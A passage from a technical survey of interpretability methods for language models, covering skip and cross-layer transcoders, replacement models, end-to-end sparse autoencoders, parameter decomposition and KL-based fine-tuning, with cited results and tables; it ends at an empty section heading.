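A transcoder has difficulty with the part of an MLP that is nearly linear. While the same $k$ features stay active, its output is a linear function of its input with rank at most $k$, so it can respond to at most $k$ independent directions. A real MLP responds to many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path that bypasses the features:

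$$\hat{y} = W_d\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_d .$$

They trained this *skip transcoder* only on the squared error in the MLP's output, since TopK already sets the sparsity. The next table gives the percentage increase in cross-entropy when each method's output replaces the MLP's. The SAEs are again trained on the MLP's output. Paulo and colleagues tested plain transcoders on only one of the models.

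| Model | Features | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE both times, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues found on other models. It also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests that training runs vary enough to affect small differences. The skip transcoder did best in every row.

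The rows match the number of active features, but L0 doesn't count the skip path, which is not sparse and uses every number in the input on every token. If an MLP were exactly linear, a skip transcoder could reproduce it with no active features. A low cross-entropy increase therefore shows that the features are sufficient together with the linear path, not that they are sufficient alone. Paulo and colleagues argue that the skip path frees the features to represent the nonlinear part of the computation, and they leave analysis of the path to later work. They also found that transcoder features, with or without the path, scored higher than SAE features on automated measures of interpretability.

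### Cross-layer transcoders

When several layers strengthen the same information in turn, separate transcoders need a feature for it at each layer. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the original MLP's output there,

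$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the MLPs and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{d,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

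Here $W_{d,i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a constant. Since $\tanh$ levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however many layers it writes to, and making it more active adds almost nothing. Seven features that pass on the same information in seven layers would add about $7\lambda$, so replacing them with one would reduce the penalty.

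Ameisen and colleagues saw this happen on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced it to features at layer 1. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it may skip steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model that such a shortcut can match the model's behaviour while hiding the true pathway.

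Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. With 88 features active per token, it left about 11.5% of the MLPs' outputs unexplained, measured as normalized squared error. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a transcoder with 30 million features left 21.7% unexplained with 235 active per token. Cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer on all the measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability that the researchers used.

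Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters than separate transcoders of the same width, because every feature needs a decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Barez and colleagues give the total as $\tfrac{1}{2}ed^2(L^2 + 3L)$ for a model with $L$ layers, a stream of $d$ numbers and $ed$ features per layer. Separate transcoders need $2ed^2L$, so the ratio is $(L+3)/4$, or 7.25 for a model with 26 layers. Training a cross-layer set for Gemma 2 9B would take an estimated 3,844 hours of H100 GPU time. Academic groups can now train smaller sets. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, trained one with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

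### Replacing every MLP at once

A *replacement model* has transcoders in place of all its MLPs, so errors can compound as they do with SAEs at several layers. The 18-layer replacement model described earlier used the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, and its top token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Separate transcoders with the same total number of features matched less often.

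The 50% figure comes from prompts that were harder than average. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from memory tasks. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show which transcoders are better. Barez and colleagues add that agreement on the top token is weak evidence of agreement across the rest of the distribution, and that the tests so far cover mostly small models and short texts.

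Errors also build up in replacement models of image networks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that an image classifier performs almost as well as before when transcoders replace only its last few MLPs, but degrades when they replace all its MLPs at every position in the image. Cross-layer and separate transcoders gave very similar results in this test. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 targeted MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] without adding error terms. The new images keep the composition, object placement and style of the originals, and differ mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

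When Ameisen and colleagues explain a model's output on a single prompt, they add the errors back as error nodes, so the output matches the original model's exactly. They therefore use two scores to measure how much of the output depends on those nodes. *Completeness* is the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or input tokens rather than errors, averaged across nodes with more weight on important ones. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes.

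If a path has three steps and 20% of the influence at each step comes from errors, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or 0.51. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even when the approximation at each step is equally good. On one example prompt, cross-layer and separate transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Some of the cross-layer advantage may come from shorter paths rather than a better approximation of each MLP. *CLT-Forge* reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

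Unusual text can make the error nodes dominate. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

### Outputs that later layers ignore

The loss for a transcoder weights every part of the component's output equally, just as MSE does for an activation. It can therefore favour a large part of the output over a small one that the prediction depends on, as in the earlier example with two directions. A transcoder can leave out information that the component doesn't use, but it is still trained to reproduce parts of the output that the rest of the network doesn't use.

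Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They built a sparse replacement model from the MLPs' own neurons by keeping only the most active ones on each token, typically 32 to 128, and setting the others to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate features. On Gemma 3 4B, this crude version's squared error was larger than the variance of the MLP's output, so always guessing the mean output would have been more accurate.

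They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The KL divergence of the replacement model fell below that of transcoders, but its reconstruction error remained substantially higher. When they added a skip path and further corrections for each neuron, the reconstruction error fell but the KL divergence did not improve. The pattern held across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not affect the model's behaviour.

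The comparison is somewhat uneven because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections partly on KL divergence and did not give the transcoders the same extra training. The lower KL divergence may therefore come as much from the loss as from the neurons. Either way, the local error poorly predicted which replacement model would behave more like the original. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons at the usual levels of sparsity.

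In later layers, a transcoder trained to predict an MLP's output often learns features that resemble the MLP's own neurons, like the copied neuron in the one-neuron example. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary but between 58% and 83% of all feature activations, with the highest shares in the largest model. They were much rarer in early layers.

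### Adding an output term

One reply to the objection is to keep the component's output as a target and add a loss term for the model's predictions. In a simple case, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained corrections on neurons with a loss that combined the squared error at each layer and the KL divergence of the whole replacement model, with the KL term rescaled to the size of the squared error.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) goes further. Its aim is to explain how a reasoning model differs from the base model it came from. Each layer of the replacement model keeps the base model's MLP and adds a transcoder, which has to supply what the reasoning model does differently. The loss includes the KL divergence between the final predictions and the squared error in the hidden states. It also includes two *bridging* terms, which switch between the models partway through. If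 $M^\ell$ is layer $\ell$ of the reasoning model, $\hat{M}^\ell$ is the same layer of the replacement model, and $h_\ell$ and $\hat{h}_\ell$ are their hidden states, the terms are

$$\sum_{\ell} \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\ (M^L \circ \cdots \circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat{h}_\ell)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\ (\hat{M}^L \circ \cdots \circ \hat{M}^{\ell+1})(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $y$ is the reasoning model's prediction.

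The first sum uses the replacement model up to layer $\ell$ and the original layers after that. It penalizes hidden states that the original layers can't use, even if later transcoders compensate for them. The second sum starts with the original layers and finishes with the replacement ones, so it penalizes transcoders that work only on the output of other transcoders. A model with 20 layers allows over a million combinations of original and replacement layers. The bridging terms cover only those with a single switch, which keeps training feasible.

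Both summed losses penalize a transcoder's errors according to their effect on the prediction, which the local loss cannot do. But neither study isolates what an output term would add to an ordinary transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied theirs to neurons, and the transcoder adapters model only the difference between two networks, while the base MLPs compute the rest. A direct test would train two transcoders on the same MLP from the same starting weights, include the output term in only one transcoder's loss, and compare their KL divergence at equal L0.

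## Whether the same output means the same computation

A lower KL divergence shows that a substituted run's predictions are closer to the original model's, but not that the later layers compute them in the same way. If those layers compute them differently, a researcher who traces the computation through the features will describe something that the original model doesn't do.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and two later MLPs, P and Q, affect the gap between the logits of tokens A and B. P adds the first number to the gap. Q adds the second number, but never more than 5. On ordinary text, the first number, $s$, lies between 0 and 5 and the second is always zero, so only P contributes to the gap. If an SAE reconstructs $(s,\ 0)$ as $(0,\ s)$, only Q contributes. The gap is $s$ with either the original activation or the reconstruction, so the KL divergence is zero on ordinary text and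 the features are exactly sufficient.

Switching off P reveals the difference between the two runs. With $s = 2$, it lowers A's probability from 0.88 to 0.5 in the original run but changes nothing in the substituted run. Unusual text also reveals the difference. At $s = 8$, the gap is 8 in the original run but only 5 in the substituted run.

For this reason Shabalin and Piotrowski want a replacement model to respond to changes as the original does, besides matching its output. For an SAE, one could write the requirement as follows. Let $F_i$ be the downstream map after a particular change $i$, such as switching off one MLP. Then

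$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(F_i(a),\ F_i(g(z))\big)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every change } i \text{ in a chosen set.}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is zero with both MLPs working and 0.43 with P switched off.

### Later-layer errors and random seeds

Braun and colleagues looked for signs that their GPT-2 Small SAEs led the model to similar outputs through different computations. They compared the three layer 6 SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases, meaning that the model predicted text about equally well with each, and measured the squared error in the residual stream at every later layer. The SAE trained only to match the output had much larger errors than the local SAE throughout. The SAE trained with later-layer terms in its loss had almost the same errors as the local SAE in the last layers, but a difference remained at layer 6, where that loss has no reconstruction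 term. They found the same pattern at layers 2 and 10.

The large errors are weaker evidence than they seem that the model is performing a different computation, because the residual stream carries an SAE's error forward even if no later component uses it. Comparing what each component adds to the stream would separate errors in the components' own outputs from error that the stream only carries forward.

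Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs of each kind from different random seeds and, for each feature, looked for the most similar decoder direction in another SAE of the same kind. Local SAEs and SAEs with later-layer terms mostly learned similar features from both seeds, but SAEs trained on the output alone learned quite different ones. Many different sets of features can therefore produce nearly the same output distribution. The seed comparison is better evidence for the later-layer terms than the reduction in later-layer error, because those terms directly reward that reduction, while no term in the loss rewards agreement between seeds.

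Even so, different features can act through the same route. Suppose the later layers respond only to the second number of an activation. Features with decoder directions $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ can both supply any positive value of that number. Their cosine similarity is −0.28, yet they have the same effect on every later component. This can be only part of the explanation, because the L1 penalty favors $(0,\ 1)$, which produces the same second number with a smaller feature value.

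The comparison with local SAEs supports the same conclusion. Features from the SAE trained on the output alone had a low average similarity to their closest local counterparts, and one group was very dissimilar. The SAE with later-layer terms was much closer to the local SAE, but the distribution of its similarities had two peaks, so it too had a group of features with no close match. Similarity alone can't show whether those features are directions that matter to the model and that the local SAE missed, or products of the new loss.

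### How strongly the output responds

If training on the output finds the directions the model depends on, pushing an activation along those directions should change the predictions a lot. Lee and Heimersheim tested this on the layer 6 SAEs of GPT-2 Small. For each passage, they picked a random feature that was active elsewhere but not in that passage, moved the activations increasingly far along its decoder direction, and averaged the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens.

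The researchers had expected end-to-end features, which are trained on the output alone, to have the strongest effects. Among three SAEs with about 30 active features per token, these features had the weakest effects. At short distances, local features also had more effect than features trained with later-layer terms, though the difference shrank at longer distances. All three kinds of features still affected the output more than random directions with no preferred orientation.

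They attribute this to end-to-end features pointing more evenly in all directions, including directions in which real activations rarely vary and which affect the output less. In the forum version of the study, Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the end-to-end SAE keeps its KL divergence low by using space outside the range of typical activations, which may be the opposite of what researchers want from a feature. They leave open whether SAEs with later-layer terms do this too.

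The hypothesis fits the earlier finding that the output tolerates end-to-end errors up to a certain distance and then changes sharply. But the test has weaknesses. Lee and Heimersheim point out that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance at the same L0. They also moved the original activations, not the much shorter reconstructions that an end-to-end SAE returns. A step of the same length is larger relative to a short vector, so the features may have more influence when the model runs on the reconstructions, as it does during SAE training, than in this test.

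### Equal performance from different features

Ordinary SAEs can also perform similarly even when their features differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained each SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared it with a reference trained on 500 million, keeping the dictionary size, sparsity and other training settings the same.

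They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature has a *counterpart* if both pairings give it the same partner. A feature with a counterpart is *shared* if both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Training activations | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
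|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

At 25 million activations, the fraction of loss recovered was already close to the reference, although most features were not yet shared. Being counterparts is also weak evidence that two features have the same meaning. One feature for medical topics, trained on 5 million activations, was matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, the features in both SAEs responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

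The functional match is looser than the scores suggest, because loss recovered is measured against zero ablation. One ReLU SAE scored 0.993 when trained on 5 million activations and 0.995 when trained on 500 million, which leaves 0.7% and 0.5% of the damage from zero ablation. The remaining damage is therefore about 40% greater with less training. The SAE with less training also had more active features per token, about 1,400 compared with 1,290. Part of the disagreement between features may therefore come from a difference in quality between the SAEs.

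Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of two SAEs should agree in the limit of unlimited data under four conditions. Both SAEs must have the same objective, their average losses must converge to the true average, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. Low loss doesn't guarantee uniqueness, and an output loss makes it harder to achieve because it doesn't constrain the decoder in directions that don't affect the prediction.

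The study varied the amount of data and not the seed, and it included no end-to-end SAEs. It cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features. That seems to conflict with the stable local features that Braun and colleagues report, but they let several features match the same partner and compared only decoder directions, which makes agreement easier. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carried little information about activations or predictions and lay in subspaces that recurred between seeds. Two SAEs may therefore find the same subspace but divide it into different features.

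### A transcoder that memorizes

A transcoder has more freedom than an SAE to compute something in a new way, because it replaces the component instead of supplying its input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, constructs a simple case. The original model returns the absolute value of each input number, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

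A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, many times in the training data. The transcoder added a feature that is active on $p$ and outputs $p$, and its features for the first three numbers changed so that they stay inactive on that input. The original model does nothing special with $p$, but memorizing it lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three.

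For example, the new feature could add $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to the output. On $p$, this correctly gives 1 in each of the first three places. If the first input drops to 0.9, the feature returns $(0.9,\ 0.9,\ 0.9)$, while the original model returns $(0.9,\ 1,\ 1)$. A small change to one input therefore reveals the different mechanism, even though the error on $p$ is zero.

Olah therefore tried adding a penalty on the difference between the derivatives of the transcoder and those of the MLP:

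$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with variance one. The right-hand side is much cheaper to estimate than the full matrices. In the example with three inputs, the MLP's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the memorizing feature's has ones everywhere, and the penalty is 6. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, though some of the remaining features stayed slightly rotated.

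A transcoder can avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because if one of the model's features is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian picks up small effects from those neurons that are unrelated to the computation. Olah presents all this as preliminary. The note also argues that transcoders can't stray too far from the model's computation, because each one has to match the true result after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

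### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, raises an objection that applies even when a reconstruction is exact. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which give the simplest description of the model's own computation. Explaining each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations.

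Suppose a model sees blue and red squares and circles, represents colour and shape separately, and uses each independently in later layers. An SAE can learn four features (blue, red, square, circle) with two active at a time, or four others (blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle) with one active at a time. Sparsity favours the combined features. If colour and shape are perpendicular directions of length one, the combined features also have a lower L1 penalty, because one combined feature needs an activation of 1.41 while two separate features need a total of 2.

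Training for sufficiency doesn't help choose between the two dictionaries. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so a loss that compares outputs, later activations or the next component's result gives them the same score, and the choice depends on the sparsity term. A limit on dictionary size can favour the separate dictionary instead, since 100 colours and 100 shapes need only 200 separate features but 10,000 combined ones. In replies to comments, those defending the post accept that SAEs sometimes learn the separate features, but add that the sparser dictionary isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

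In another example, a model computes some function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that lie on a complicated curve in all its training data. The model treats the inputs as independent and makes no use of the curve, but an SAE may still learn one feature for each short segment of it. One commenter suggests that end-to-end training largely solves this problem because it takes a feature's effect on the output into account. But a code for the position along the curve determines both inputs, and therefore the output, so it would be sufficient on the training data and would fail only on points off the curve. Another commenter argues similarly that a transcoder can describe an MLP in terms of curve segments even if the MLP only rotates the plane, and a reply from the post's side agrees.

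*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations. If that is right, an SAE could be sufficient at every layer even if the model uses none of the SAE's features.

Defenders of SAEs respond partly by setting a lower standard for them. Olah distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation. He argues that if each feature has one meaning and the features together explain the activation, they validly describe what it contains, even if the computation is hard to follow in those terms. A commenter on the Apollo post argues similarly that knowing a model represents "red square" is already valuable, whatever units the model uses internally. Later effects of "red" can be recovered by combining those of "red square" and "red circle". One objection is that this defence would also cover raw neurons, which represent the activations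 without error but which researchers gave up as units of explanation.

Defenders also argue that if changing a feature has the expected effect on the output, the feature is not just a pattern in the data. Such interventions rule out directions that don't affect the output, but they don't identify the model's own features, since a direction close to one of them, or a combination of several, would have a similar effect. The objection is therefore strongest against claims about mechanism. Someone who wants to know what information reaches the later layers can accept most of the objection and still use an SAE.

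### Decomposing the weights

The Apollo post suggests studying the weights, because they contain everything the model does with its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a way to do this called parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original and aims to find those that give the shortest description of the network's behaviour on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute this takes. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method uses simpler components and trains a function to predict which ones are needed for each input, instead of keeping a fixed number.

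The latest version, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each piece reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A trained function gives it an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for the current token. The method multiplies the piece by any number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so it can remove all of a piece with importance 0 but none of a piece with importance 1. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every combination of these multipliers.

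This requirement is much stricter than the one a substituted run imposes. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. A test that removes everything unimportant at once could treat both as unnecessary, because removing them together leaves the output unchanged. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, which shows that the pieces have an effect. The requirement also discourages splitting one mechanism into many near-copies for different inputs, because the copies not needed for an input may be switched on anyway and make the combined output too large.

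Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues train on random ones and on ones an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Cross-entropy rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 with random combinations, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with the important pieces alone, depending on the cutoff for importance.

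The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) when the number available varied eightfold, while transcoders on the same model used nearly all the features they were given. This supports the claim that the pieces reflect structure in the model and not just the size of the dictionary.

The stricter requirement holds only in part. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. When they compared their method with transcoders on matched training objectives, it no longer had a clear advantage in cross-entropy at equal sparsity. But the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training objective.

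Scaling up is a further difficulty. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the 2026 method to single weight matrices in larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge picked out the one text that didn't belong with a piece of the weights 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. With their own method, which links each piece to a sparse feature of the activations, the judge succeeded 62% of the time. They argue that weights alone allow many decompositions, and that activations show which of them the model uses.

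Cao and colleagues train their method to reconstruct both the activation and the matrix's own output, so their loss resembles the losses for SAEs and transcoders. Their method scales best so far, but it omits the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, which was meant to guarantee the same mechanism. They left it out because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

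### Tests that could settle the matter

Interventions are the most direct test because they can distinguish two computations that produce the same output. For an end-to-end SAE, a researcher could switch off each later attention head and MLP in turn, in both the original and the substituted run, and compare how the predictions change. If the SAE had shifted part of the computation from one component to another, the predictions would change differently in the two runs, as they did with P and Q.

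For transcoders, it matters where the researcher measures the effect of a change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a partly independent check, in which researchers predict the effect with the transcoder and then observe the original model. In its example, the original model answers "Sacramento" after the change. A transcoder with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original model.

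Another intervention is to swap layers between the two models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* ran its replacement model with some of the original layers put back. When the training loss omitted the bridging terms, the error in the hidden states stayed low, but the KL divergence of these mixed models rose substantially. Small average errors at later layers therefore do not show that replacement layers can work with the original ones. With the bridging terms, every mixed model was closer to the original than the full replacement was.

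Testing on text from other distributions would expose codes that depend on accidents of the training data, such as the curve or the repeated input. It would also test computations that ordinary text rarely needs. Bushnaq suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits could leave its output distribution mostly unchanged, because the rest might get most common predictions roughly right. If so, codes could achieve a low average KL divergence on web text while missing most of what a model does. But even matching outputs on new text wouldn't prove that the computation is the same, since two different algorithms can agree on every input.

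Comparing features across seeds tests whether the loss determines them. Strong disagreement, as in SAEs trained on the output alone, means that a researcher can't treat one run's features as the model's own units. Agreement is less informative, because the sparsity penalty might lead every seed to learn a "blue square" feature even if the model uses colour and shape separately.

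## Whether the shortfall is missing features or a correctable error

Local SAEs mostly learn similar features from different random seeds, while SAEs trained on the output alone do not. A researcher might therefore want to keep the local features and correct the reconstruction errors that damage the output. This works if a local SAE has learned nearly the right features and adds a small systematic error. If it has learned the wrong features, no correction can recover the information missing from its code.

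Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, $(a_1,\ a_2)$, and the later layers use both. One SAE returns $(a_1,\ 0.8a_2)$ and another returns $(a_1,\ 0)$. Multiplying the second number by 1.25 corrects the first SAE's output completely. The second SAE must be given a new feature, because $a_1$ contains no information about $a_2$.

### A short fine-tune with KL divergence

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and added KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million. The fine-tuning loss is

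$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}} .$$

The factor $\alpha$ is recalculated for every batch. The loss needs it because the squared error was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalized. If the squared error is 2.0 and the KL divergence is 0.01, a plain sum would be 99.5% squared error. With the rule, $\alpha$ is 200 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2.0 + 200 \times 0.01) = 2.0$. A 10% reduction in either quantity then lowers the loss to 1.9. Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out of the loss.

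The total also stays at 2.0, the value of the squared error alone, so a sparsity penalty tuned during the first phase keeps its relative weight in the second. The number of active features in ReLU SAEs still drifted a little, so Karvonen adjusted the penalty by 0.1% at each step to hold that number steady. Google DeepMind's loss for Gemma Scope 2 uses the same rule with an adjustable weight $\beta$, which is 1 in Karvonen's version.

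Karvonen's squared error term compares the reconstruction with the activation at the SAE's own layer, which Braun and colleagues' later-layer terms don't do. His full end-to-end baseline runs use his own loss throughout training, so they don't test either of Braun and colleagues' losses. Keeping the squared error term seems to have little effect on validation loss, which was almost the same when he fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, but the squared error was much worse without it.

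The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 65,000 features, of which 20, 40, 80 or 160 were active per token. A smaller check used Pythia-160M, with 16,000 SAE features and 80 active per token. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

Fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. With 40, 80 or 160 active features on Gemma, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. The saving can be much larger when training many SAEs. Karvonen estimates that training six SAEs end to end at a middle layer could need up to 48 times as much compute to run the language model, because each step takes four times as much, the model must run through all its layers, and the six SAEs can't share activations.

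With only 20 active features, the fine-tuned SAE did worse than the end-to-end one and had not finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone already did about as well as full end-to-end training. One explanation is that 160 active features can include most of what the output depends on, whatever the loss, while 20 must leave much of it out. The choice of features would then matter most when few can be active. But training on more tokens or changing the learning rate might also close the gap at 20.

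### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse: they left the SAE alone and changed the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$Wx + ABx .$$

If $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, the added matrix $AB$ has rank at most $r$ and far fewer parameters to train than $W$. They put such adapters on the attention and MLP weights and trained only the adapters, to minimize the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE and the original model.

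After 15 million tokens, this training had removed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy increase for Google DeepMind's earlier Gemma Scope SAEs, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17. The percentage removed was highest for SAEs with few active features, for narrow SAEs and for larger models, perhaps because these started with larger increases. The adapters had not finished converging, so longer training might have removed more.

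Chen and colleagues also compared training times with end-to-end SAEs trained on KL divergence alone. All the SAEs had 64 active features per token.

| Model | Cross-entropy reached | Local SAE and adapters | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.55 | 107 hours | not reached |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours |
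| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | 213 hours |

The adapters were 2 to 20 times as fast as end-to-end training at reaching the losses both methods achieved. But on Llama, the end-to-end SAE finished with the lower loss. Its loss might have fallen further, since Chen and colleagues stopped training after more than a week and did not tune the learning rate.

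The method also helps when several SAEs run at once. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy was 7.83 before adaptation and 2.78 after it.

One objection is that the adapters change the model under study. Functional sufficiency compares $F(g(z))$ with $F(a)$ for the same frozen $F$, but the adapted system computes $F'(g(z))$ with a new downstream map $F'$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable for some purposes, but reply that running the model with an SAE already departs from the original, and that the adapters bring the predictions closer to it. They also found that activations in the later layers moved slightly closer to their original values, so the adapters don't seem to make the model reach its predictions in a different way.

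The reply is reasonable for someone who wants a sparse model with nearly the same behaviour, but less convincing for someone who wants to know how the original weights use the features, because the adapted weights now use them instead. The adapters also affect the model when no SAE is present. Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 70.0% to 68.8% with the adapters, though the smaller and larger Gemma models scored slightly higher with them.

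Changing the model helps diagnose the shortfall because it acts like a refitted readout. In the Gemma Scope experiments, the adapters were only on layers after the SAE, so they could not alter the codes. Any improvement must have come from information already in the codes of the current and earlier tokens. At least 30% of the cross-entropy increase could therefore be removed without new features.

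The correction also seems to be simple. Adapters on only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapters on all the later layers. A correction there reaches every later component through the residual stream, so adapting one layer can achieve most of the reduction if the same error affects them all.

### Gains that do not add up

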